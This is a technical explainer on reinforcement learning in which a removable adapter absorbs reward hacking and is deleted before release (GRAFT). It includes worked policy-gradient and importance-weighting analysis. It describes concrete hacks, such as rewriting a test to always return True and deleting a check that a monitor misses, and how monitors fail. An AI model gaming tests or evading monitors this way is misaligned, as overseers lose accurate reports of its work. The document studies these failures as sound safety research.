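# Reinforcement learning when the full model generates the rollouts but only part of it is deployed

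## Why the trained model and the shipped model can differ

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own repeated attempts at a task. A program or a second model scores each attempt, and an update to the network's parameters makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers rely on it for coding and mathematics, where a computer can do the scoring. The updates reinforce whatever scored well, including behaviour the developers don't want. Some recent methods address this by training a slightly larger network than the one the developers plan to release. The extra parameters take up the unwanted behaviour, and the developers delete them at the end. For most of training, the larger network therefore makes the attempts, and the smaller network that people will use learns from behaviour it did not produce.

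### A coding task with a loophole

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a small task. The model receives two short Python files. One holds a puzzle that asks for an expression combining given numbers, such as 3, 5 and 7, to equal a target, such as 22, using each number exactly once. The other holds the test that checks the answer. The model returns both files and earns a reward of 1 if the returned test passes. It can earn that reward by writing 3 × 5 + 7, or by ignoring the puzzle and replacing the body of the test with a line that always returns True.

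The developers want the model to solve the puzzle without cheating, but the reward is the same either way. The task is small enough that Khalifa and colleagues can also compute a true reward, which checks the expression against the original puzzle and isn't used in training. They define a reward hack as an attempt that passes the test but fails this true check. More loosely, the term covers any behaviour that earns reward while defeating the purpose of the task. One of their models, with 7 billion parameters, was first trained on examples of which only about 1.2% cheated. By the end of reinforcement learning, it rewrote the test in about 96% of its attempts. Real projects rarely have a separate true reward, because developers who had one would train on it.

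### From rewards to updates

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule for choosing outputs, and write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters. A rollout $\tau$ is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from a policy. Its probability is the product of its token probabilities.

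Training aims to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$. Nobody can differentiate a test that simply passes or fails. The probability of a rollout, however, is a smooth function of the parameters, and that turns out to be enough. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ for any positive probability $p$, the gradient of the expected reward is itself an average over sampled rollouts, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives:

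$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\right]$$

This is the policy gradient. To apply it, practitioners sample rollouts, score them, and adjust the parameters to raise each rollout's log-probability in proportion to its reward. With raw rewards, the gradient estimate is very noisy, so they first subtract a baseline, typically an average reward. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all possible rollouts sum to one, so a constant reward for every rollout contributes zero to the expected gradient. The reward minus the baseline is the rollout's advantage. Updating on it makes better-than-average rollouts more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely.

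GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is the variant that most of the experiments on this subject use. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. For each prompt the policy produces a group of $G$ rollouts, and the advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward relative to the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

(The full objective also limits how far a single batch can move the policy.) If one of four attempts at the puzzle above solves it, one guts the test and two fail, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training reinforces the real solution and the gutted test equally. Gutting the test also works on puzzles the model cannot solve, so it tends to become more common in later groups. Once all four attempts gut the test, every reward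 equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the puzzle no longer provides a training signal.

### What a penalty teaches

Reward hacks occur in leading models as well as in toy puzzles. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) lists recent cases that include flattering users, cheating on machine-learning tasks by using the test data, and bypassing the code that grades a solution. A common countermeasure is a monitor, a classifier that reads the rollouts and flags any in which it detects unwanted behaviour. The monitor may be a keyword search, a second language model with instructions, or a probe, which is a small classifier applied to the network's internal activations. Developers then subtract a penalty from each flagged rollout's reward or drop the rollout from the update.

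A perfect monitor would largely solve this problem, but real monitors miss some hacks, and the pattern of the misses can matter more than their number. Wong and colleagues consider a monitor that is right 90% of the time and errs at random. In their coding task, the expected reward of a hack is then 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. If the missed 10% all share some feature, such as a reassuring explanation after the code, a hack with that feature gets the full reward every time, and reinforcement learning is very good at finding such hacks. When Wong and colleagues applied penalties from actual probes and language-model judges, most runs still ended in reward hacking, whereas simulated monitors with random errors did as well or better at the same or lower accuracy. Under the judge, the share of hacks with an explanation block after the code rose from 5% to 29%.

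In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Countdown-Code with a monitor that flags every test replaced by a trivially passing one, but no other hack. When they penalized flagged rollouts, the model stopped replacing tests entirely but learned to delete the check that each number appears exactly once, which it did in about 26% of rollouts. Developers who relied on the monitor would see no hacking. The penalty pushes the reward for replacing a test below the group's average, while deleting the check still gets the same reward as an honest solution. Dropping flagged rollouts has the same flaw, because deleting the check keeps its positive advantage. In smaller experiments by Ward and colleagues, filtering also left hacks the monitor didn't detect.

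### Gradient routing

The monitor's verdict can also determine which parameters a rollout is allowed to change, without changing the reward. This is called gradient routing, which *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced as a general training technique. The whole network processes each example as usual, but in the backward pass, where training works out how each parameter should move, a mask chosen for that example sets some of the gradients to zero. To remove a capability, the paper proposes a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate, which adds new neurons to the network, confines what the network learns from the labelled examples to those neurons, and then deletes them.

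Routing's main advantage over filtering is that deleting the new neurons can also remove what the model learned from unlabelled examples. This is possible because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the new neurons contain features for the unwanted behaviour, they are also active on unlabelled examples of it. The network's error on those examples is then already small, so there is little gradient to build the same features elsewhere. In a test on children's stories where only some of the stories about forests were labelled, Expand, Route, Ablate removed the topic more thoroughly than filtering did, but the model performed worse on other stories.

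Cloud and colleagues applied the technique to language models during pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to imperfect labels, and Anthropic used it to build modules that developers can switch on or off. Pretraining text exists before the model does, so it does not depend on which parts of the network are active. In reinforcement learning, the network generates its own training data, so the active parts can affect that data. Cloud and colleagues had tried one small case, an agent moving on a five-by-five grid. They noted that whatever remains after the deletion has to behave coherently by itself, a condition that may not hold elsewhere.

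Ward and colleagues applied gradient routing to reinforcement learning on language models in a method called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning). They freeze a pretrained model and add two equally large sets of new neurons to every layer. The RETAIN adapter, with parameters $\theta_R$, is the kept part, and the FORGET adapter, with parameters $\theta_F$, is the removable part. Training on a flagged rollout changes only the removable part, while training on an unflagged rollout changes both. After training, they delete the removable part, a step called ablation.

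The reward is still just as flawed, but a hack that the monitor misses now earns no more reward than a similar hack that it catches, so training no longer favours undetected hacks. The full network may well learn to hack. The developers accept this, betting that most of the hacking will be stored in parameters they will delete before deployment.

### Two policies and one source of rollouts

GRAFT therefore involves two policies that share most of their parameters. The full model, $\pi_{R+F}$, is the network with both new parts switched on. The deployed subnetwork, $\pi_R$, is the base network plus the kept part, and it is what the developers release. Inside each layer the relation is simple addition. Where the full model computes

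$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x),$$

with $\mathrm{MLP}$ the original block of neurons and $g_R$ and $g_F$ the two additions, the deployed subnetwork computes the same sum without $g_F(x)$.

At the start of training, both additions output zero, so the full model and the deployed subnetwork behave identically. They diverge as the removable part learns. The method depends on this divergence, because if the method works, only the full model hacks the reward. The difference between the configuration that samples rollouts and the one developers release is called the configuration mismatch.

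Which model samples the rollouts matters because the policy gradient is an average over rollouts of the policy being improved. Learning from that policy's own rollouts is on-policy, and learning from another policy's rollouts is off-policy. When the full model $\pi_{R+F}$ samples the rollouts, training is therefore roughly on-policy for the full model and off-policy for $\pi_R$, the network that will ship. A little off-policy learning is routine. Developers often take several update steps on one large batch, so by the last step the model differs slightly from the one that produced the batch. An importance weight corrects for this drift, and smaller or fewer steps reduce it. Smaller steps do not close the gap between $\pi_{R+F}$ and $\pi_R$ in the same way, because a removable part that works as intended makes the two behave differently however slowly it learned.

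The deployed subnetwork must get better at the task even though the full model generated the rollouts, and some of what the full model learned about the task may be lost with the part that is removed. The subnetwork must also avoid learning the hack, even though every hack the monitor missed could change the part that is kept. Ward and colleagues also describe a simpler failure, in which the full model in some settings ends up hacking in every rollout and no honest solutions remain to learn from.

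Sampling every rollout from the deployed subnetwork would remove the mismatch, but Ward and colleagues note that their algorithm without full-model rollouts is ordinary GRPO on $\pi_R$. On the task with the loophole, that means training the network the developers intend to release directly on a flawed reward. Adding a penalty brings back the pressure towards undetected hacks. Masking the flagged rollouts doesn't help either, because with the removable part switched off there is nowhere to route them, so masking only filters them out.

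The developers could instead train the deployed subnetwork only on tasks without a loophole, if they have any. This is safe enough, but it may do little to improve performance on other tasks. When Ward and colleagues trained a model solely on a separate set of programming problems that could not be hacked, its performance on Countdown-Code improved only slightly.

Sampling from the full model may even help prevent undetected hacks. If the full model already gets its reward through a hack that the monitor flags, an undetected hack earns little or no more than the group average, so training has little tendency to amplify it. Ward and colleagues suggest this as one reason why undetected hacks did not emerge in their Countdown-Code runs. The effect depends on sampling from a network that hacks, so sampling from the deployed subnetwork instead would remove it.

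GRAFT mixes rollouts from the full model and the deployed subnetwork. The full model generates most of them, on the task with the loophole. The deployed subnetwork generates the rest, called anchor rollouts, either on a similar task that can't be hacked or on the original task with a penalty for flagged hacks. Anchor rollouts train the deployed subnetwork directly, with the removable part of the model switched off. In the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, 64 of every 1,088 rollouts (about 6%) were anchor rollouts.

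## Theory: which gradient the deployed part receives

Whether the full model's unflagged rollouts help the deployed part depends on how the developers compute that part's loss. They can compute it with the removable part on, with it off, or with it off and each rollout weighted. These methods give the same updates at the start of training, while the full model and the deployed part alone still behave identically, but they train the deployed part towards different goals as the removable part learns. The probabilities in the examples below are made up for illustration.

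### Leaving both parts on

GRAFT samples from the full model and computes the loss on those rollouts with both parts on. Writing $A(\tau)$ for the advantage of a rollout, and setting aside for now that GRAFT masks the flagged ones, the kept part receives

$$g_{\text{full}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{R+F}}\left[A(\tau)\,\nabla_{\theta_R} \log \pi_{R+F}(\tau)\right] = \nabla_{\theta_R} J(\pi_{R+F}).$$

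The same policy generates the rollouts and appears inside the logarithm, so $g_{\text{full}}$ is an ordinary on-policy gradient and needs no importance weight. (The GRPO loss in GRAFT does contain probability ratios, but each compares an older and a newer version of the same configuration.) However, $g_{\text{full}}$ improves the full model's reward. As Ward and colleagues point out, without anchor rollouts the procedure never directly optimizes the deployed subnetwork's outputs.

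The deployed subnetwork may improve anyway. A small step of size $\eta$ along $g_{\text{full}}$ changes its expected reward by about

$$\eta\;\nabla_{\theta_R} J(\pi_R) \cdot \nabla_{\theta_R} J(\pi_{R+F}),$$

which is positive as long as the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. They are equal at the start, so the first steps help both models. Nothing guarantees this later on.

A toy case shows how the benefit can shrink. Suppose that solving a puzzle comes down to one yes-or-no decision, to which the kept part contributes a score $r$ and the removable part a score $f$, and that the full model succeeds with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r+f)})$. With $r = 0$ and $f = 3$, the full model solves the puzzle 95% of the time and the deployed subnetwork 50% of the time. The deployed subnetwork has much more to learn, and the slope of its own success rate with respect to $r$ is 0.25. The slope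 for the full model is only 0.045, because the removable part is already doing the work. The kept part therefore gets less than a fifth of the update it would get from the deployed subnetwork's own objective. (The same arithmetic helps the developers when the behaviour in question is a hack.)

The two gradients can even point in opposite directions. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta et al., 2026) gives an example in which the sampler differs from the deployed model by a hint in the prompt, rather than by extra parameters as in GRAFT. The policy takes a shortcut with probability $\theta$ and otherwise uses a robust method. The shortcut always works with the hint and never without it, while the robust method works with probability $\beta$ either way. The expected reward with the hint is $\theta + (1-\theta)\beta$, which is highest when the policy always takes the shortcut. Without the hint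 it is $(1-\theta)\beta$, which is highest when the policy never takes the shortcut. By analogy, the kept part could come to rely on features that only the removable part supplies, so that the full model would do well but the kept part would fail on its own.

Sampling from one subnetwork and updating another caused trouble earlier with dropout, which switches off a random subset of neurons on each forward pass. Hausknecht and Wagener (2022), in *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, found that reinforcement learning code typically drew one subset while sampling and a new one for the update. An action that was likely under the sampling subset could then be very unlikely under the new one, which sent its log-probability towards minus infinity and made the gradients explode. On three simulated robot tasks, A2C, a standard policy gradient algorithm, earned almost no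 reward by the end of training at every dropout rate they tried. When they saved each subset and reused it for the update, the gradient was unbiased and training was stable.

This is a good argument for using the same configuration in both phases, as GRAFT does. With dropout, matching the phases also gives the right objective, because the goal is good average performance over all the random subsets. But GRAFT releases one particular subnetwork, so matching the phases gives a correct gradient for a model that will not be released.

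### Switching the removable part off

The obvious alternative is to keep the full model's rollouts but compute the loss with the removable part off:

$$g_{\text{imit}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{R+F}}\left[A(\tau)\,\nabla_{\theta_R} \log \pi_R(\tau)\right].$$

This trains the right network on another network's behaviour. To see where it leads, take rewards of 0 or 1, leave out the baseline and hold the full model fixed. The update then climbs

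$$\sum_\tau \pi_{R+F}(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\log \pi_R(\tau),$$

which is the objective for supervised training on the full model's successful rollouts. Its maximum is $\pi_R(\tau) \propto \pi_{R+F}(\tau)\,R(\tau)$. In other words, the deployed subnetwork learns to copy the full model's successes in the proportions in which the full model produces them. How well the subnetwork's own attempts score never enters. Dropping the flagged rollouts removes the flagged hacks from the material to be copied, but if one in five of the remaining successes is a hack that the monitor missed, a perfect copy will hack in one in five of its attempts.

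*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) reports this pattern in a retrieval system that learned from data collected under a different policy. Without weights, the system got better at reproducing the high-return actions in the data, but the estimated value of its own policy fell.

Two features of ordinary policy gradients also stop working. One is the harmlessness of the baseline. On-policy, subtracting a constant $c$ from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Here it adds

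$$-c\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{R+F}}\left[\nabla_{\theta_R} \log \pi_R(\tau)\right],$$

which is generally not zero and, for positive $c$, pushes the deployed subnetwork away from everything the full model does, good or bad. (*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) derives a similar effect for updates with capped weights.) The other is a natural brake on punishment. When a policy learns from its own rollouts, a failure that becomes rare also stops appearing in the batch, so the pressure against it fades. The full model goes on producing the failure at its own rate regardless of what the deployed subnetwork does, so the update can keep pushing down a log-probability that has no lower limit.

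None of this matters much if the two policies are close. Classical theory still guarantees improvement in that case, as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) notes. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error of the unweighted gradient by a constant times the square of the rollout's length, where the constant reflects how far the two policies disagree on a single token. That paper is concerned with tiny numerical differences between two programs running the same network. A removable part that has learned to hack creates a much larger gap, and does so in the behavior the developers care about.

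### Weighting each rollout

The standard repair is to multiply each rollout by its importance weight, the probability of the rollout under the deployed subnetwork divided by its probability under the full model:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{\pi_R(\tau)}{\pi_{R+F}(\tau)}.$$

Writing the expectation as a sum over all possible rollouts shows why this works, because the full model's probability cancels:

$$\begin{aligned}
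g_{\text{weight}} &= \sum_\tau \pi_{R+F}(\tau)\,\frac{\pi_R(\tau)}{\pi_{R+F}(\tau)}\,A(\tau)\,\nabla_{\theta_R} \log \pi_R(\tau) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_R}\left[A(\tau)\,\nabla_{\theta_R} \log \pi_R(\tau)\right] = \nabla_{\theta_R} J(\pi_R).
\end{aligned}$$

This is the deployed subnetwork's own policy gradient, estimated without sampling from it. Agrawal and colleagues prove the same identity for rollouts sampled with a hint. Computing the weight requires running the network over the finished rollout twice, once with the removable part and once without it. This takes much less compute than generating new text.

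### A worked example

Suppose that late in training a rollout on the Countdown task can end in four ways, with the following probabilities.

| Outcome | Reward | Full model | Deployed subnetwork | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Failure | 0 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 4.7 |
| Flagged hack | 1 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Unflagged hack | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

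The last column is the deployed subnetwork's probability divided by the full model's. Individual rollouts within an outcome will have different weights, but their average has to equal this ratio, as Agrawal and colleagues show for successes and failures. If $k$ is an outcome and $P_{R+F}(k)$ and $P_R(k)$ are its total probabilities under the two policies, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{R+F}}\left[w \mid k\right] = \sum_{\tau \in k} \frac{\pi_{R+F}(\tau)}{P_{R+F}(k)} \cdot \frac{\pi_R(\tau)}{\pi_{R+F}(\tau)} = \frac{P_R(k)}{P_{R+F}(k)}.$$

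Weighting the rollouts changes what the deployed part learns from. Of 1,000 full-model rollouts, 650 are flagged hacks with a combined weight of only 20, and 100 are failures with a combined weight of 470. Most of the full model's successes get little weight because the deployed part would not have achieved them. The failures get more weight because the deployed part would have failed much more often than the full model did.

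Uneven weights make the estimate noisier. If the quantity being averaged has variance $s^2$ and is unrelated to the weights, its weighted mean over $n$ rollouts has a variance of about $s^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. An ordinary mean of $m$ rollouts has variance $s^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]},$$

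where the approximation holds for large $n$ because the weights average one. In the example,

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = \frac{0.50^2}{0.20} + \frac{0.47^2}{0.10} + \frac{0.02^2}{0.65} + \frac{0.01^2}{0.05} \approx 3.46,$$

so the effective sample size is about 29% of the actual one. A thousand full-model rollouts are worth about 289 from the deployed subnetwork. Even that is a best case, because any variation of the weights within an outcome increases $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ further.

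Effective sample size is a useful but incomplete warning sign. *AIS* (2026) describes a method for training on rollouts from a lower-precision copy of the model. The method uses effective sample size to set how far to move from the unweighted gradient towards the weighted one. The paper notes that a high effective sample size doesn't show whether weights were needed at all, and that the gradient can be noisier than the measure indicates if the largest weights fall on the rollouts with the largest advantages.

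Suppose the developers drop the flagged rollouts, as GRAFT does for the kept part. Unflagged hacks then make up $0.05/0.35$, or about 14%, of the full model's remaining rollouts before weighting, and $0.01/0.98$, or about 1%, after weighting. By this measure alone, weighting looks like a clear safety improvement.

### Why exact weighting removes the protection

The improvement is misleading, because the weights undo more than the mismatch. Let $M(\tau)$ be 1 for a flagged rollout and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be the baseline. With flagged rollouts dropped, the cancellation from before gives

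$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{R+F}}\left[w(\tau)\,(1 - M(\tau))\,(R(\tau) - b)\,\nabla_{\theta_R} \log \pi_R(\tau)\right] \\
&\qquad = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_R}\left[(1 - M(\tau))\,(R(\tau) - b)\,\nabla_{\theta_R} \log \pi_R(\tau)\right].
\end{aligned}$$

The right-hand side does not contain the removable part. It is the gradient the developers would get if they deleted the removable part, sampled from the deployed subnetwork and filtered out the flagged rollouts. Exact weighting therefore gives the same gradient as filtering in expectation, but it is noisier in any finite batch, because rollouts sampled directly from the deployed subnetwork would all count in full.

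For the two sides to match, they must use the same baseline, which takes some care in practice. The average reward of the unflagged rollouts in the example is 0.71 for the full model and 0.52 for the deployed subnetwork. Reproducing filtered training therefore means weighting the rewards before averaging them. (The standard deviation that GRPO divides by would need the same treatment.)

Having the removable part on could protect the kept part in two ways, and exact weighting cancels both. First, a full model that already hacks in flagged ways may sample fewer unflagged hacks. If it samples them half as often as the deployed subnetwork would, each one gets a weight of 2, which exactly offsets the lower frequency. Second, computing the loss with both parts on may make each unflagged hack change the kept part less, through the proposed effects called inoculation and absorption. The weighted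 loss uses $\log \pi_R$, which is computed with the removable part off, so it can't benefit from this, and neither can the unweighted imitation update.

The reward is still flawed. An unflagged hack earns 1, the same as an honest solution, so its advantage is just as large. On a puzzle the deployed subnetwork can't solve honestly, only an unflagged hack earns any reward. Suppose the subnetwork hacks undetected on 1% of its attempts at such a puzzle and fails on the rest, and each round of training doubles the odds of a rewarded attempt. After seven rounds, the odds have risen from 1 to 99 to 128 to 99, so it hacks on more than half of its attempts.

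Weighting does not prevent this growth, because the weight on a hack rises as the deployed subnetwork produces it more often. At the rates in the table, an unflagged hack has a weight of 0.2. If the deployed subnetwork's rate rises to 5% while the full model's stays the same, the weight is 1, and at 20% it is 4. Weighting therefore discounts unflagged hacks while they are rare in the deployed subnetwork and amplifies them once they are common. The early discount might be enough for a short run. Over a long run, weighting will probably have the same outcome as filtering, which left undetected hacks in the small experiments by Ward and colleagues.

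None of this shows that GRAFT's own update is safe. The kept part learns from a batch in which 14% of the usable rollouts are hacks, and GRAFT relies on the removable part to weaken each hack's effect on the kept part. Exact weighting doesn't rely on this weakening, but it reduces the number of hacks. Which method is better depends on how much the removable part weakens each hack's effect, and we can't determine that from the policy gradient alone.

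### Long rollouts

The table treats a rollout as one choice among four outcomes. A real rollout consists of hundreds or thousands of tokens, and its weight is the product of the probability ratios at all of them:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_R(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{R+F}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Small disagreements compound. Suppose that the ratios are independent and log-normal, so that $\log \rho_t$ has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average ratio under the full model has to be 1, which fixes the mean of $\log \rho_t$ at $-\sigma^2/2$. Then $\mathbb{E}[\rho_t^2] = e^{\sigma^2}$, and multiplying over $T$ tokens gives

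$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = e^{\sigma^2 T}, \qquad \frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} \approx e^{-\sigma^2 T}.$$

For rollouts of 1,000 tokens, the effective sample size is 41% at $\sigma = 0.03$, a typical disagreement of about 3% per token, and about 1 in 22,000 at $\sigma = 0.1$. In the second case, a batch of 1,024 rollouts would hold almost no information, and the rollout with the largest weight would largely determine the update. The effective sample size halves every 770 tokens at $\sigma = 0.03$ and every 69 tokens at $\sigma = 0.1$.

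These losses come on top of the loss from the outcomes. If the token-level noise were independent of the outcome, the second moments would multiply, so the 29% from the table and the 41% would together leave about 12%.

Real ratios are neither independent nor log-normal, and they can be worse behaved than ratios that are. *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied the case in which one program samples and another computes gradients, both with the same parameters. In the model they measured, exact weights on single tokens made their bound on the gradient's sampling error more than twenty times as large as it was with no weights. Most of the increase came from a small number of tokens to which the two programs assigned very different probabilities. Such differences should be more likely between two configurations with different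 parameters, most obviously at the token where a rollout turns towards a hack.

Many practitioners therefore keep the weights manageable by weighting each token's gradient by its own ratio $\rho_t$ instead of by the product of the ratios. As *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) explains for a different sampling scheme, a token-level weight corrects the distribution of the next token given the text so far, but it doesn't correct for another policy having generated that text.

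This gap is serious for hacks. Suppose the first token of a rollout determines which of the four outcomes follows, and the two policies agree on every later token. Sequence-level weighting applies a weight of 0.2 to the whole of an unflagged hack. With token-level weights, only the first token gets the 0.2, and the several hundred tokens that carry out the hack each get a weight of 1. The weight on honest solutions similarly falls from 2.5 to 1 after the first token, so from the second token onwards unflagged hacks again count for 14% of the unflagged rollouts. The deployed subnetwork therefore receives a properly discounted gradient for starting the hack but a nearly undiscounted one for carrying it out.

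In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) require only that an off-policy update leave the optimal policy unchanged. They prove that, for a broad class of updates without a KL penalty, even this requires the weights at the optimal policy to equal the full sequence-level weights, up to a constant for each prompt, on every rollout whose reward differs from the baseline. This leaves few alternatives to the full weights, whose variance typically grows exponentially with length, which they consider impractical for language models.

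Their way around it is to add the KL penalty, which lowers a rollout's reward by $\beta \log (\pi(\tau)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau))$ and so discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The optimal policy under this penalty is

$$\pi^*(\tau) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)/\beta},$$

and every rollout that the reference model can produce has the same penalized reward under it. If the baseline is the average penalized reward of the group, all advantages at the optimum are zero, whichever policy sampled the rollouts. An unweighted update then leaves the optimum in place.

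This deals with the sampling mismatch without any weights, but it doesn't remove the hacks. An honest solution and an unflagged hack both have $R = 1$, so the optimum multiplies the reference model's probability of each by the same factor. Hacks therefore keep their original ratio to honest solutions where the reference model can produce both, but where it can only hack, nearly all outputs become hacks as $\beta$ becomes small. The option also wasn't available in GRAFT's 8-billion-parameter runs, which used no KL penalty.

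### Behaviour the full model never samples

Weights can only rescale rollouts that the full model generates, so the derivation of $g_{\text{weight}}$ requires the full model to give positive probability to every rollout that contributes to the deployed subnetwork's gradient (the support condition). Language models meet this condition in principle, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes, because the softmax that produces their token probabilities never outputs exactly zero.

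Some sampling settings can make exact reweighting impossible. In their experiments with a 135-million-parameter model, Ward and colleagues sampled each token from only the 50 most likely candidates. A token that the full model ranked 51st would never appear, even if the deployed subnetwork gave it a high probability, and no finite weight could correct for its absence. Developers who wanted exact weights would have to sample from the full model's entire distribution.

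Even when the condition holds in theory, a finite batch can effectively violate it. Suppose that the full model's rate of honest solutions falls to 1 in 10,000 while the deployed subnetwork's stays at 50%. About 90% of batches of 1,024 rollouts will contain no honest solution, so they can't reinforce one. In the remaining batches, an honest solution has an average weight of 5,000 and dominates the update. The estimator is still unbiased, but only because these rare, very large updates make up for the batches with no honest solutions. Weighting therefore can't fix the failure in which GRAFT's full model ends up hacking in every rollout. The developers would need another source of honest rollouts, such as the anchor rollouts.

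### Published attempts

GRAFT never weights rollouts from the full model to train the deployed subnetwork, or the reverse. Its main-task loss compares the full model only with itself, and its anchor loss does the same for the subnetwork. At least two other methods do weight rollouts from one parameter configuration to train another, but for a different purpose.

The closer of the two is *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (Ding, 2026). GRPO gets no learning signal from a maths problem when every attempt at it fails. For these problems, Ding briefly trains a small adapter on the reference solutions, samples new attempts with the adapter on, and replaces failures in the batch with the successful ones. The reinforcement learning update then changes only the base model, with the adapter off, and Ding discards the adapter. As in GRAFT, one configuration samples some of the rollouts and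 another is deployed, but in LSPO the removable part helps with the task.

Ding derives the full sequence-level weight between the two configurations but then uses clipped token-level ratios. Ding does not claim that the resulting gradient is unbiased, because the method also selects only successful rollouts. The adapter produced at least one success on about 43% of the 10,864 groups in which every attempt had failed. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best scores across 16 measures averaged 59.9, compared with 56.1 for training without the adapter. Ding did not run the same method without the weights, so the gain could come entirely from the extra successes.

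*Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to a model's parameters before it generates rollouts, to make its attempts more varied, and then updates the noise-free model with capped token-level weights. The noise corresponds to the removable part.

Both methods try to keep the sampler close to the model being trained so that the rollout weights stay usable. Ding uses a small adapter and trains it for only four steps at a time, and Bai and colleagues adjust the amount of noise during training. GRAFT can't do the same without defeating its purpose, because the full model is supposed to hack and the deployed subnetwork is not. No published method appears to weight rollouts across such a gap, where the removable part is meant to absorb unwanted behaviour.

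## Theory: how excluded behaviour can leak into the deployed part

Without such weights, GRAFT relies on the removable part to limit leakage. Leakage is unwanted behaviour that the kept part learns, so it survives ablation. Unflagged hacks are the main source, because they earn full reward and update both parts. How much leaks depends on how many unflagged hacks the full model samples and how much each one changes the kept part. The toy models below are only illustrations.

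### Why the baseline matters

Masking the flagged rollouts does not fully keep flagged hacks out of the deployed part. The probabilities of all outcomes sum to one, so an update that makes failures less likely makes everything else more likely, including flagged hacks. Flagged hacks also raise the whole-group average that ordinary GRPO uses as its baseline. The other rollouts then tend to fall below the baseline, and on balance the deployed part learns to make them less likely. Ward and colleagues found that this made the deployed part less stable, so GRAFT's baseline averages only the rewards of unflagged rollouts.

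The change also seems to close a second channel for leakage. Take the full model from the earlier worked example, in which 65% of rollouts are flagged hacks and 5% are unflagged ones. Suppose each part holds a separate score for each outcome, and a softmax turns the summed scores into probabilities. An average update that masks the flagged rollouts changes the kept part's scores in these proportions:

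| Outcome | Whole-group baseline (0.90) | Unflagged-only baseline (0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | +0.033 | +0.057 |
| Failure | −0.084 | −0.071 |
| Flagged hack | +0.042 | 0 |
| Unflagged hack | +0.008 | +0.014 |

With the whole-group baseline, the kept part's largest gain is for the flagged hack, even though that part never trains on flagged hacks. GRAFT's baseline removes that gain but increases the gain for the unflagged hack.

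The same thing holds more generally. Let $M = 0$ mark an unflagged rollout and let $b_U = \mathbb{E}[R \mid M = 0]$ be the average unflagged reward. Differentiating $b_U$ as a ratio, $\mathbb{E}[(1-M)R] / \mathbb{E}[1-M]$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-M)(R - b_U)\,\nabla_{\theta_R}\log \pi_{R+F}\right] = P(M=0)\;\nabla_{\theta_R}\,\mathbb{E}\left[R \mid M=0\right],$$

with every expectation taken over the full model's rollouts. The left-hand side is the kept part's update, apart from GRPO's clipping and its division by the standard deviation. So the kept part learns to raise the average reward of the full model's unflagged rollouts, and an unflagged hack raises that average exactly as much as an honest solution does. (In a real network the outcomes share neurons, so the zero in the table would only be approximate.)

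### An additive model of leakage

To see how much hacking could leak over a whole run, we can measure it in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the hack rate. Let the full model's log-odds be $-3 + r + f$, where $r$ comes from the kept part and $f$ from the removable part. The deployed subnetwork's log-odds are then $-3 + r$. Both $r$ and $f$ start at 0, so both models start with a hack rate of 4.7%, which is also the rate Ward and colleagues measured in their 8-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning.

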